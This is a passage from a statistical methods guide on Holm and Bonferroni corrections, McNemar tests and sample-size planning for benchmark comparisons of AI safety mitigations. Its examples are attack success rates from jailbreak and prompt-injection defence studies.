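| 5 | 9.9 | −0.4 to 20.2 | passes |
| 6 | 9.4 | −0.9 to 19.7 | fails |
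| 12 | 1.1 | −9.3 to 11.4 | fails |

Mitigation 5 passes although its interval includes zero. The two results are consistent because the verdicts use Holm's correction, while the intervals use Bonferroni's.

Intervals that match Holm's verdicts do exist for one-sided tests, but they are of little use. Brannath, Kluge and Scharpenberg (2024), in *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals for graphical test procedures*, explain that if any comparison in the family fails, the interval for each one that passes covers every value above zero. For mitigation 1, the interval would show only that attack success fell, not by how much. Holm noted in 1979 that his procedure could not produce smaller confidence sets than Bonferroni's. For this reason, a draft European guideline on clinical trials advised researchers to use simple intervals such as Bonferroni's.

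When a comparison passes, Holm's procedure transfers its whole share of α to the remaining comparisons. Brannath and colleagues instead keep part of that share to estimate the size of the effect, and a setting between 0 and 1 determines how much. The resulting intervals always give more information than the verdict alone, and the method rejects more hypotheses than Bonferroni but fewer than Holm. Schultzberg considers the calibration impractical for a platform that runs experiments on a large scale, but that objection has less force for a team with 12 comparisons. The method does, however, give only one-sided bounds.

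Calculating each confidence interval at its comparison's own Holm threshold does not guarantee a joint confidence level of 95%. Campelo and Wanner report that level for their table of 21 comparisons, although the interval widths fit this method and the last interval is an ordinary 95% one. If the tests are independent and the true effects differ so much that their ranking is nearly certain, the chance that at least one of 21 such intervals misses its true value is about 17%.

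Schultzberg also argues that Bonferroni makes planning easy. The team puts α/K into the ordinary sample-size formula, and the resulting power applies to every comparison. Under Holm's procedure, the threshold for a comparison depends on the other results, so the power of that comparison does too. This is a good reason to plan with Bonferroni's threshold, but the team can still analyse the results with Holm's procedure, which never has lower power. Campelo and Wanner recommend this combination when every comparison must have the planned power.

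Frane notes that Bonferroni also limits the expected number of false positives to α, which is a stricter standard than limiting the chance of having any. Holm's procedure does not limit the expected number to α, because one false positive loosens the threshold for the next test. With two useless mitigations, the expected number can reach 0.10 in the worst case, although it is only 0.051 if the tests are independent. *Why are two mistakes not worse than one* (2016) proposes controlling the expected number of false claims for this reason. This number matters to a team that plans to deploy every mitigation that passes.

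### What Holm's extra rejections are worth

Bonferroni misses some mitigations that work. Holm gave an example with ten one-sided tests, in which four effects are zero, four are very large (six standard errors) and two are moderate (three standard errors). The probability of detecting both moderate effects is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's procedure. The gain comes from the four large effects, which pass first and relax the thresholds for the rest. When few interventions work, Holm's procedure gains little over Bonferroni. In Campelo and Wanner's table, Bonferroni would have passed 11 comparisons instead of 12.

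Schultzberg compared Bonferroni and Holm on 1,296 Spotify experiments. When the family included only the metrics that a change was meant to improve, Bonferroni would have led to deployment in 23.1% of comparisons and Holm in 27.7%. Holm's looser later thresholds can't easily explain this gap. Deployment required at least one of these metrics to improve significantly, and both procedures hold the smallest p-value to the same threshold, so they should disagree only when the smallest p-value belongs to a metric that got significantly worse. That is unlikely to happen in 4.5% of comparisons. In Schultzberg's own simulation, the two procedures had identical power to detect at least one effect.

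The same reasoning applies to the choice between mitigations. If the team only wants to know whether any mitigation works, or will deploy the one with the smallest p-value, Holm's procedure has no advantage over Bonferroni. It helps when the second or fifth mitigation also matters, for instance because it is cheaper to run or because the team wants to combine several. Schultzberg concedes that the case for Bonferroni weakens with eight or more metrics and suggests shortening the list, which a team with 12 candidate mitigations often can't do.

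For most benchmark comparisons, it makes sense to use Holm's procedure to test for significance and to publish Bonferroni intervals next to the adjusted p-values, with a note that the two can disagree. If the decision depends on how large the effect is, not just whether there is one, using Bonferroni for both the tests and the intervals is easier to defend.

### When a comparison does not pass

Mitigation 6 did not reach significance under Holm's procedure, but its estimated effect is only half a point smaller than that of mitigation 5. Even the interval for mitigation 12, which looks useless, includes the ten-point fall the team hoped for. Holm was explicit that accepting a null hypothesis is not a discovery, because the procedure does not limit the chance of missing a real effect.

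*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Without a defence, 74% of attacks succeeded, with a 95% interval from 69% to 79%. For five of the six defences that did not use a separate guard model, the attack success rate was inside that interval. This is weak evidence that those defences do nothing, since a defence could cut attack success by four points and still be inside the interval.

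The sixth defence had a rate of 65% and an interval from 59% to 70%, which overlaps the undefended interval. But a paired test gave a p-value of 0.0003, because 43 attacks succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it. The test treated repeated attempts at the same harmful behaviour as independent, so the true p-value is probably larger. Even so, checking whether intervals overlap is no substitute for testing the difference.

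How much we can learn from a non-significant result depends on the data. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's memory, applied Holm's procedure to 108 comparisons with 40 runs per condition. Ten were significant, and in all ten the attack succeeded in every or almost every run under one condition and in none under the other. By Fisher's exact test, a fall from 40 successes to 30 would have a p-value of about 0.001, above the first threshold of 0.0005, so a defence that stopped a quarter of attacks could easily have missed significance. But if the attack succeeded in all 40 runs both with and without the defence, its true success rate with the defence in that setting is probably above 90%, and the defence can't be helping much.

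The team needs an equivalence test to claim that a mitigation makes no relevant difference. This reverses the null hypothesis, which is now that the effect is at least as large as some limit in one direction or the other. The natural limit is the smallest relevant difference, the smallest change that would matter for the decision. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and take the larger p-value.

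With an equivalence limit of ten points, mitigation 12 has p-values of 0.0065 against a fall of ten points and 0.001 against a rise of ten. Tested alone, it would count as equivalent to the baseline at the 5% level. But if the team would have made this claim about any mitigation with an effect close enough to zero, all 12 equivalence tests belong in one family. Mitigation 12 then fails because its larger p-value, 0.0065, is above the first Holm threshold of 0.0042. The team therefore can't tell from this run whether mitigation 12 works.

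A non-inferiority test, such as the earlier one for over-refusal, checks only one of the two limits. *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials* reports that researchers conventionally judge non-inferiority by the confidence interval, and that there is less guidance on correcting intervals than on correcting p-values. Bonferroni's intervals are useful here because the team can compare them directly with the limit.

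### Why significant effects look too large

A mitigation passes partly because it works and partly by luck on these items. The measured effects of mitigations that pass are therefore too high on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a mitigation truly lowers attack success by ten points and the standard error is again 3.6. To pass the strictest threshold, its measured effect must be at least 10.3 points, which is more than its true effect. Among runs in which it passes, the measured effect averages 13.1 points.

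Smaller effects are detected less often and overestimated more. A mitigation that truly lowers attack success by five points passes in only about 7% of runs, and in those runs its estimated reduction averages 11.9 points.

Correction makes this bias worse. Significant estimates for the ten-point mitigation would average 11.3 points at an uncorrected threshold of 5% and 13.1 at the corrected threshold. More items reduce the bias. With about 425, the standard error would be two points, and significant estimates would average 10.1 points even at the corrected threshold.

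Schultzberg recommends using the width of the interval to judge how far to trust a significant estimate. An effect of 4.5% with an interval from 4.1% to 4.9% would probably lead to the same decision at either end. If the interval instead runs from 0.1% to 9.0%, the true effect could be negligible.

Simultaneous intervals also remain valid after selection. The probability that all 12 contain their true values is at least 95%, so the team can pick any of them after seeing the results and keep that guarantee, which ordinary 95% intervals don't provide. But the estimate in the middle of the chosen interval is still biased upward, so a team that needs an unbiased figure for the chosen mitigation should measure it again on new items.

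## Choosing a test for a single comparison

Holm's procedure needs a valid p-value for each of the 12 comparisons. For outcomes that are either harmful or safe, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose outcome differs between the baseline and the mitigation.

### Pairing outcomes by item

An item's score is 1 if it changes from harmful to safe under the mitigation, −1 if it changes from safe to harmful, and 0 if it stays the same. The average score equals the fall in the attack success rate. In the running example, 14% of items score 1 and 4% score −1, so the average is 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10.

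The square of the score is 1 for every item that changes, in either direction, and 0 for the rest. Its average is therefore 0.18, the share of discordant pairs (items on which the two systems have different outcomes). A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

variance = discordant share − difference² = 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17.

With n items, the standard error of the difference is √(0.17/n), which gives the 3.6 points used earlier for 130 items.

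An unpaired test treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts, so their variances add up to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.37. The team would need 2.2 times as many items to get the same precision as a paired test.

Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance by twice the covariance between the two systems' scores. Here 16% of items are harmful under both systems, whereas independent outcomes would give 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. The covariance is the difference, 0.10, so pairing lowers the variance from 0.37 to 0.37 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.17. The variance falls because some requests are hard for both systems to handle safely and others are easy for both. Miller calls this reduction "free" because the team has already run both systems on the same items. The paired test requires item-level results, so a reader who has only two published attack success rates is limited to the unpaired test.

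### McNemar's test on one table

Here is one possible result for a mitigation tested on 130 items:

| | Harmful with mitigation | Safe with mitigation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful at baseline | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Safe at baseline | 5 | 86 | 91 |
| Total | 25 | 105 | 130 |

Attack success fell from 30% to 19%. McNemar's test sets aside the 106 items with the same outcome under both systems. If the mitigation makes no difference to the rate, each of the other 24 is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 24 tosses split at least as unevenly as 19 to 5, in either direction:

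p = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626 + 42,504)/2²⁴ = 0.0066.

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value to 0.0041. Other versions replace the coin-toss calculation with a normal curve. McNemar's z-test divides the surplus of 14 items by √24, the standard deviation it would have if the mitigation did nothing. The paired z-test divides the measured difference by its own standard error, using the variance formula above. That formula subtracts the squared difference, so the standard error is slightly smaller and the p-value lower than in McNemar's z-test. The paired t-test uses the same calculation with a slightly wider curve.

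The last column of the next table shows how often each test gives a false positive when a mitigation has no effect. It assumes 130 items, of which 9% on average change in each direction by chance, and Holm's first threshold of 0.0042. An ideal test would give 42 false positives in 10,000 runs.

| Test | p-value for the table above | False positives per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 0.0066 | 21 |
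| McNemar z | 0.0043 | 31 |
| Mid-p McNemar | 0.0041 | 36 |
| Paired t | 0.0039 | about 40 |
| Paired z | 0.0032 | 47 |
| Unpaired z | 0.042 | not calculated |

The threshold falls in the middle of this list, so on the same data the mitigation passes with three of the tests and fails with the other three. A team that picks its test after seeing the results can choose one that gives the verdict it wants, so the test needs to be registered along with the family.

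The exact test is conservative because its p-values come in steps. With 24 discordant pairs, the exact p-value is 0.0015 for a 20 to 4 split and 0.0066 for a 19 to 5 split. At a threshold of 0.0042, only the first split is significant under the exact test, which gives an error rate of 0.15%. Both are significant under the mid-p test, which raises the error rate to 0.66%. Averaged over runs with different numbers of discordant pairs, the mid-p test's error rate is slightly below the target here, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

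Holm's proof requires that guarantee, so the exact test is the safer default, and it need not lose much power. If one more item in the table had changed from harmful to safe, the exact p-value would have been 0.0041 and the mitigation would have passed.

*EvoSafeHarness* reports discordant counts for all 15 combinations of model and task domain, so readers can redo the tests. For GLM-5 on finance tasks, the defence stopped ten attacks that had succeeded without it and let through two that had failed without it. The exact p-value is 0.039. An unpaired z-test on the attack success rates, 21.4% without the defence and 10.0% with it, would give 0.06.

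The 13 significant reductions come from testing each combination at 5%, and 11 of them would pass Holm's procedure. Those 11 have p-values of 0.00004 or less. The next smallest is 0.016, above its threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. That result is for Sonnet 4.6 on file-system tasks, where seven attacks succeeded without the defence and none with it. Its mid-p value is 0.0078, so it would pass with the mid-p test, bringing the total to 12.

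### Accuracy far into the tail

An error in the smallest p-value matters most. If that value is slightly too large, all 12 comparisons can come out non-significant, and if it is too small, the result can be a false positive.

A test that looks acceptable at the 5% threshold can be a poor input to Holm's procedure. The smallest p-value has to meet a threshold of 0.0042, or about 0.2% in each tail of the distribution, and normal approximations are least accurate in the tails. For example, if 40% of the items on a 30-item benchmark change at random, evenly in both directions, the paired z-test has a false positive rate of 6.7% at the 5% threshold, which is 1.3 times the intended rate. At the 0.42% threshold, its false positive rate is 0.71%, or 1.7 times the intended rate.

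The problem is clearest when every change goes in the same direction. If seven of 30 items change, all from unsafe to safe, the exact p-value is 0.016. The paired z-test gives 0.0025, which would pass Holm's first threshold.

The bootstrap does worse on these data. It draws 30 items at random, with replacement, from the 30 in the run, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies. But no item in this run became harmful, so every resample shows either a benefit or, if it misses all seven changed items, no difference. The chance of missing all seven is (23/30)³⁰, or 0.035%. Doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.0007, less than a twentieth of the exact p-value.

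Using too few resamples also adds noise. With 1,000 resamples, a threshold of 0.0042 depends on about two in each tail. Drawing 100,000 would remove that noise, but the evidence would still come only from the same seven items.

The number of discordant pairs is a better guide to the accuracy of these approximations than the number of items. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts is a small sample for this purpose if only eight outcomes change.

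### What simulations found

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often different confidence intervals contain the true value. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating the average of many independent results as normally distributed. Checking whether such a confidence interval excludes zero serves as a test, as it does with Bonferroni's intervals.

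Each experiment used 100 randomly drawn sets of true values and simulated 200 datasets per set at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, or 80,000 datasets in total. The experiments tested intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. For a single model's score on 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When two models answered the same items, both the normal and the bootstrap intervals were again too narrow on small samples, even though the bootstrap used 10,000 resamples.

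Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two systems' answers. Its prior makes every success rate equally likely for each system and the correlation positive on average. Updating this prior with the data gives a range of plausible differences between the two success rates.

This method had close to the right coverage in their simulations, but the main test favoured it because the simulated success rates and correlations came from the same distributions that the method assumes in advance. That guarantees a Bayesian interval the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases where the assumption was wrong, such as models that nearly always succeed or fail. Coverage there was generally at least as high as that of the normal approximation, but the normal approximation has poor coverage on small samples.

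Arawjo studied evaluations with 15 to 100 items. His simulations used artificial data, including deliberately awkward distributions, and random subsets of real benchmark results. For each method he measured average and worst-case coverage, false positives and power. For yes-or-no outcomes on shared items, he recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, together with an interval by Bonett and Price.

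The Bonett–Price interval is simple to calculate. It adds one imaginary item to each of the two discordant counts and then uses the ordinary paired formula. The added items matter most when the data contain little variation. If a mitigation changes no outcomes on 70 items, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the mitigation does nothing. The Bonett–Price interval for the same data runs from about −4 to 4 points.

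Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that normal and bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small samples. In his simulations, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage for paired yes-or-no data, even at 100 items. He found that the Bonett–Price interval does better than the Bayesian one on worst-case coverage and false positives, and runs much faster. He also found that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items, whereas Bowyer and colleagues expected their methods to do no worse than the normal approximation on large samples.

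The decline probably comes from how the method samples. It draws 10,000 candidate values from its prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. As the number of items grows, fewer candidates fit, so the interval depends on only a handful of them. More draws or a better sampling scheme might fix that. The disagreement about worst-case coverage is more basic. A method can have the right coverage on average over all possible success rates and still have the wrong coverage at the rates a team faces, which are often near zero on safety benchmarks. Worst-case coverage is more relevant for a fixed benchmark and a known baseline.

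Neither study establishes how the methods perform at Holm's first threshold. For 12 comparisons, that threshold corresponds to a confidence level of 99.58%, just beyond the highest level that Bowyer and colleagues checked. Arawjo ran 300 replicates for his paired comparisons, which is too few to measure the false positive rate at that threshold, because even a perfectly calibrated test would produce only about one false positive.

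One of Arawjo's demonstrations shows that a poor interval can still fail badly after correction. He ran eight prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, treated the results on all 120 as the truth, and repeatedly drew 20 tickets to simulate a small evaluation. Without correction, the simplest bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two prompts in 88% of draws. After he widened the intervals to cover all 28 pairs of prompts, at least one of the 28 still missed its true value in about 90% of draws. With Bonett–Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of draws.

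The bootstrap intervals missed so often partly because two prompts can give identical results on all 20 tickets. The interval then has zero width, and raising the confidence level doesn't widen it. The corrected bootstrap rarely separated prompts that were truly tied, so false positives were less of a problem. The Bonett–Price interval was also conservative. With 20 tickets, it ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% when Arawjo used 80.

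The recommended test and interval can also give conflicting results in close cases. For the mitigation tested on 130 items, the mid-p value of 0.0041 is just below the threshold, but the Bonett–Price interval at the matching level, −0.1 to 21.3 points, includes zero.

### The smallest p-value a test can give

The number of discordant pairs limits how small the exact test's p-value can be, however well a mitigation works. If all b discordant pairs favour the mitigation, the two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵇ, the probability that b fair coin tosses all land the same way. Eight pairs give 0.0078 and nine give 0.0039, so a comparison needs at least nine discordant pairs to pass the first threshold for 12 comparisons.

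| Comparisons in the family | First Holm threshold | Fewest discordant pairs that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 9 |
| 60 | 0.00083 | 12 |
| 390 | 0.00013 | 14 |

Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about one pair to the number required. Pairs in the wrong direction add more. To pass at 12 comparisons, a mitigation that makes one item harmful has to make 12 others safe, and one that makes two harmful has to make 15 safe. The smallest possible mid-p value is half as large, at 1/2ᵇ, so eight pairs are enough for that test.

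A mitigation can only make an item safe if the baseline failed on it. If the baseline gives harmful responses on eight items or fewer, no mitigation can pass the first threshold as an improvement, even one that stops every attack. All 12 mitigations share the baseline, so this affects all of them at once. (A later threshold could be loose enough, but only after six other mitigations had passed by making things significantly worse.)

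To expect nine harmful responses, the team needs 30 items at a baseline attack success rate of 30% and 450 items at 2%. Those sample sizes would suffice only for a perfect mitigation, so the team should plan for far more items.

The result for Sonnet 4.6 on file-system tasks illustrates the floor. The defence stopped all seven attacks that had succeeded, so its p-value of 0.016 was the lowest possible. A better defence would have scored the same, so lowering the p-value would require more tasks or stronger attacks.

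If a team tests its mitigations only on items where the baseline failed, to get more discordant pairs, the test is invalid because those items can change in only one direction. Suppose a useless mitigation flips 9% of all items from harmful to safe by chance. In the table for 130 items, about 12 of the 39 harmful items would become safe. The test would include no safe items that could become harmful, so the p-value would be 0.0005. The team can use a pilot run to find harder prompts, but it then has to rerun the baseline on the selected prompts and use only the new results.

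### Eleven clean sweeps that missed the threshold

The floor also explains an odd result in Wu and colleagues' tests of security instructions for coding agents. In 11 of their comparisons on malware generation, the instructions did better than the rival defence wherever the two differed, yet none of the 11 was significant.

Wu and colleagues averaged the severity of the generated malware within each of eight malware families and compared the eight averages, rather than pairing individual prompts. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring direction, and checks whether the ranks in one direction add up to more than chance would explain. The test suits graded scores because large differences count for more than small ones. But if all n differences favour the same defence, their sizes don't affect the p-value, which is 2/2ⁿ, the same minimum as in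 McNemar's test.

If all eight families differ in the same direction, the p-value is 0.0078, just below the corrected threshold of 0.01. If even the smallest difference goes the other way, the p-value doubles to 0.016. All eight families must therefore have differed in the same direction in each of the 31 comparisons that passed.

In the other 11 comparisons, one defence also beat its rival on every family except those where both reduced the severity to zero. The test discards these ties, which leaves fewer families to compare. The lowest possible p-value is 0.016 with seven families left and 0.031 with six, so all 11 comparisons missed the threshold.

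The same effect complicates the results for jailbreaks. The number of significant comparisons on malware generation fell from 31 with ordinary prompts to 19 under one attack and 12 under another. Wu and colleagues point out that both attacks also made the rivals' outputs less severe, lowering their average score from 2.01 to 1.38 and 1.19. The median number of families without a tie fell from eight to six under the first attack and seven under the second, which is too few for a typical comparison to reach significance. Most of the comparisons that missed the threshold still favoured the security instructions (31 of 41 under the first attack and 38 of 48 under the second). The severity scores are therefore better evidence than the counts. With the most specific instructions, average severity rose from 0.42 to 0.56 and 0.68, so protection did weaken, but by much less than the drop from 31 to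 12 suggests.

Pairing by prompt would have raised the number of possible pairs from eight to 80, since the test set had ten prompts per family. The floor on the p-value would then have been irrelevant in most comparisons. Wu and colleagues had some reason to use families, because prompts about the same kind of malware are not independent. But with eight units and a threshold of 0.01, a comparison could count as a finding only if all eight families differed in the same direction, which they could have worked out before running any prompts.

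## Calculating how many benchmark items are needed

A team can calculate how many items it needs before the run, first for one comparison and then for the whole family.

### One comparison

Miller gives a formula for two systems that answer the same items:

n = (z for α/2 + z for power)² × variance / difference².

The difference is the smallest relevant difference, which is ten points in the example with 12 mitigations, and the variance of the item scores is 0.17. The two z values are distances on the normal curve, measured in standard errors. At a two-sided threshold of 5%, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all runs would fall short by chance. For 80% of runs to pass, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. The standard error is √(variance/n), so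 the team needs the n at which ten points equal 2.80 standard errors:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.17 / 0.10² ≈ 134.

To guarantee the same power under Holm's procedure, the team replaces α with the strictest threshold, α/12. The first z value rises from 1.96 to 2.87, and n rises to 234. The correction requires 100 extra items, and since all 13 systems answer every item, there are 1,300 extra responses to generate and judge.

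These figures apply to the paired z-test. The exact McNemar test needs about 250 items for the same power. The figures below use the simpler z-test formula unless labeled as exact-test figures, so a team that plans to use the exact test should add a margin.

### Choosing the smallest relevant difference

The formula divides by the square of the difference to be detected, so the choice of that difference affects the number of items more than any other choice. To detect a fall of five points instead of ten, with the same share of discordant pairs, the team would need 976 items instead of 234.

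It is better to base the calculation on the smallest effect that would justify a mitigation's drawbacks than on the effect it showed in a pilot. The winner's curse probably inflates the pilot effect of a promising mitigation, and that effect is not the smallest that would matter. If a mitigation slows every response and blocks a few harmless requests, the team might accept those drawbacks for a ten-point fall in attack success but not for a three-point fall. The smallest relevant difference is then between three and ten points, and the team has to commit to a number before the run.

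Campelo and Wanner argue that researchers should set this number even if they have more data than they need. With 10,000 items, each of 12 comparisons can detect a difference of about 1.6 points, so a statistically significant effect may be too small to matter.

Campelo and Wanner standardise the difference by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the item-level differences. In the example this is 0.10/√0.17, or 0.24. The variance then drops out of the formula, which is convenient if the team has no earlier data. But it is hard to say whether 0.24 matters without converting it back to points, which requires the variance. They acknowledge that their own field has no generally accepted values for the standardised difference.

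### Estimating the discordant share

The variance depends mostly on how many items change outcome in either direction. Miller suggests estimating such quantities from earlier evaluations. For a ten-point fall and 12 comparisons, the formula gives these results:

| Share of items that change outcome | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (every change is an improvement) | 124 |
| 12% | 152 |
| 18% (the example) | 234 |
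| 30% | 399 |
| 38% (the two systems' outcomes are unrelated) | 509 |

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the share of items that change outcome. If nine of 50 pilot items change, the estimate is 18%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%, so the number of items needed could range from 124 to about 420. Item-level results from earlier mitigations on the same benchmark are more useful if they cover a few hundred items. This share will also differ among the 12 mitigations. A rewritten system prompt may change many more outcomes than a filter that blocks a few outputs, so the team should plan for the largest share it considers plausible.

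Software may not take this share as an input. The power function in *evalci* uses a formula for two separate samples by default, which corresponds to the last row of the table. For a single uncorrected comparison, it gives 291 items instead of 134. The library also has a simulation option that allows for shared item difficulty, but its documentation describes the setting as only indicative. Holm's correction is a separate function in the library, so the team has to include the stricter threshold in the power calculation.

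### How the number grows with the family

A larger family needs more items, but the required number grows slowly with family size. The next table uses the families from the earlier discussion of how to count comparisons, plus a family of five.

| Comparisons in the family | Strictest threshold | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 134 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 199 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 234 |
| 60 | 0.00083 | 298 |
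| 78 | 0.00064 | 308 |
| 390 | 0.00013 | 371 |

Each doubling of K adds 27 or 28 items, so n grows roughly with the logarithm of K. This is because the tails of the normal curve thin out very quickly, so halving the threshold moves the cut-off only a little further from zero.

The first few comparisons account for most of the extra items. Going from one comparison to 12 adds 100 items, and going from 12 to 78, which is enough to rank all 13 systems, adds another 74. If the team wants the ranking, the correction is not a good reason to avoid it. Halving the smallest relevant difference adds far more items than either step.

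In Miller's example, the smallest relevant difference is three points and the variance is 1/9. One comparison then requires 969 questions, and he concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. With 12 comparisons, the same inputs give about 1,700 questions.

### When the benchmark has a fixed size

Many teams use an existing benchmark and cannot add items. They can instead solve the formula for the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that the benchmark can detect with the stated power. Miller recommends this calculation for deciding whether an evaluation is worth running.

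The variance itself depends on the difference, since it equals the discordant share minus the difference squared. Solving for the difference with that in mind gives

minimum detectable difference = √(c × discordant share / (n + c)),

where c is the squared sum of the two z values (7.85 for one comparison, 13.7 for 12 and 18.1 for 78). With a discordant share of 18%, the results in percentage points are:

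| Items | 1 comparison | 12 comparisons | 78 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.4 | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| 200 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| 400 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

On 100 items, a mitigation would have to cut attack success from 30% to about 15% to have an 80% chance of passing the strictest threshold for 12 comparisons. If no candidate mitigation could plausibly do that, the team should find more items or test fewer candidates.

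*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports this calculation for a family of 666 comparisons, covering every pair of 37 models, with 100 respondents. The minimum detectable standardised difference is 0.28 for a single comparison and 0.48 after correction. Detecting a difference of 0.28 under the corrected threshold would have required only about three times as many respondents.

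### What power means for a family

With 12 comparisons, a team might want each working mitigation to have an 80% chance of passing, or only the average working mitigation to have that chance. It might instead want at least one working mitigation to pass, or all of them.

Statisticians who design clinical trials have names for most of these. Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, call the chance of detecting one nominated effect marginal power. The chance of detecting at least one is disjunctive power, and the chance of detecting all of them is conjunctive power. The required number of items depends heavily on which one the team chooses and on how many mitigations work:

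| Aim | Items if all 12 work | Items if only one works |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance that at least one working mitigation passes | 50 | 234 |
| Working mitigations pass 80% of the time on average | 180 | 234 |
| 80% chance for each working mitigation, however many others work | 234 | 234 |
| 80% chance that all 12 pass | 280 | not applicable |

These figures assume that the tests are independent and that every working mitigation has the effect in the example. The figure of 50 is also too low for the exact test, which requires about 75 items. On 50 items, only about nine outcomes would change, and all nine would have to be improvements for a mitigation to pass.

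The shared baseline makes it harder to detect at least one effect, because the tests of different mitigations then tend to miss real effects together. Vickerstaff and colleagues calculated sample sizes for trials that measure four outcomes, each with a standardised effect of 0.2. A 90% chance of detecting at least one effect requires 325 patients per group if the correlation between outcomes is 0.2, and 529 if it is 0.8. A 90% chance of detecting a specified effect requires 716 patients per group.

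A team that wants to find any mitigation worth pursuing can reasonably plan for at least one success only if it is confident that several of its candidates work. The second column of the table shows how much difference this assumption makes. The nominated-effect standard makes more sense if each mitigation has its own advocates. *A Preplanned Multi‐Stage Platform Trial for Discovering Multiple Superior Treatments* makes this point about trials in which different companies supply the treatments, since each company cares about the chances of its own product.

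The last aim is relevant if the team plans to deploy the mitigations only as a complete set. Hunter, Miratrix and Porter (2021), in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, explain that a claim that every effect is real needs no correction, because all the tests have to pass. Each test can therefore use the full 5% significance level, but it needs about 98% power for all 12 to have an 80% chance of passing together, so this aim takes more items than any other.

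### Planning for worst-case, median or mean power

Campelo and Wanner offer three ways to plan for Holm's changing thresholds, which range from α/12 to α in the example.

The worst-case design uses a threshold of α/12 for every test, which requires 234 items. As described earlier, this design uses Bonferroni's threshold for planning and Holm's procedure for the analysis.

The median design aims for 80% power in half of the tests. For K′ tests to reach the target, the team should divide α by K′, because the K′ loosest thresholds run from α down to α/K′. Campelo and Wanner's text gives the divisor as K − K′ + 1, which reverses the order. If the team wanted all 12 tests to reach 80% power, this rule would divide α by 1 and give 134 items, the same number as with no correction. The error matters little for the median design, where dividing by six gives 206 items and dividing by seven gives 213.

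The mean design is the one they recommend for general use. It has no simple formula, so they find n by trial and error, in a procedure they call Algorithm 2. In the example it works like this:

1. Start with the number of items for a single uncorrected test, which is 134.
2. Calculate the power of a test at each of the 12 thresholds, α, α/2 and so on down to α/12.
3. Average the 12 results. With 134 items they range from 80% down to 48%, and the average is 58%.
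4. If the average is below 80%, add one item and return to step 2.

The procedure stops at 203 items, where power is 93% at the loosest threshold and 72% at the strictest. Campelo and Wanner consider this a good tradeoff because it requires fewer items and the lowest power is not far below the target. In their example, which has a target of 90%, the lowest power levels off at about 85% as the number of comparisons grows.

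### Where the mean-power calculation goes wrong

The calculation assigns each mitigation a fixed threshold, α/12 for one, α/11 for another, and so on. In a real run, a mitigation gets a threshold looser than α/12 only if others have already passed. If only one of the 12 mitigations works, the other 11 will almost never pass, so the one that works has to meet α/12. With 203 items, its power is then 72%. The 93% at the top of the range applies to a test that comes after 11 successes, which won't happen in this case.

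If all 12 mitigations work, the calculation is too pessimistic. Only the smallest of the 12 p-values is tested at α/12, and it is very likely to pass, after which Holm's correction tests the others at less strict thresholds. The table shows the average power per working mitigation, again assuming independent tests.

| Mitigations that work | Power with 203 items | Power with 234 items |
|---|---|---|
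| 1 of 12 | 72% | 80% |
| 6 of 12 | 76% | 84% |
| 9 of 12 | 80% | 87% |
| 12 of 12 | 87% | 93% |

So 203 items give 80% power if about nine of the 12 mitigations work, but a team rarely knows in advance how many will. Hunter and colleagues warn that researchers tend to assume all their effects are real because they chose to test effects they expected, and that power can fall substantially if they are wrong.

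The worst-case design is the better default because it needs only 31 more items and maintains the target power however many mitigations work. The mean design is easier to defend if each item is expensive, such as a long agent task that a person has to grade, and the team has good reason to expect most of its candidates to work. It might have such a reason if they are all versions of a mitigation already shown to work.

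Vickerstaff and colleagues also advise planning with Bonferroni's threshold, although they prefer a more powerful procedure for the analysis. They simulated trials with 260 patients, enough to give each outcome about 80% power without correction. With four uncorrelated outcomes and a real effect on every one, power per outcome was 62.3% under Bonferroni and 73.2% under Holm. This 11-point gap is the best case for Holm, because all four effects were real. With only one real effect, the two corrections would have had almost the same power. The gap also narrows a little when outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, power fell to 69.7% under Holm and barely changed under Bonferroni.

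### Simulating the family

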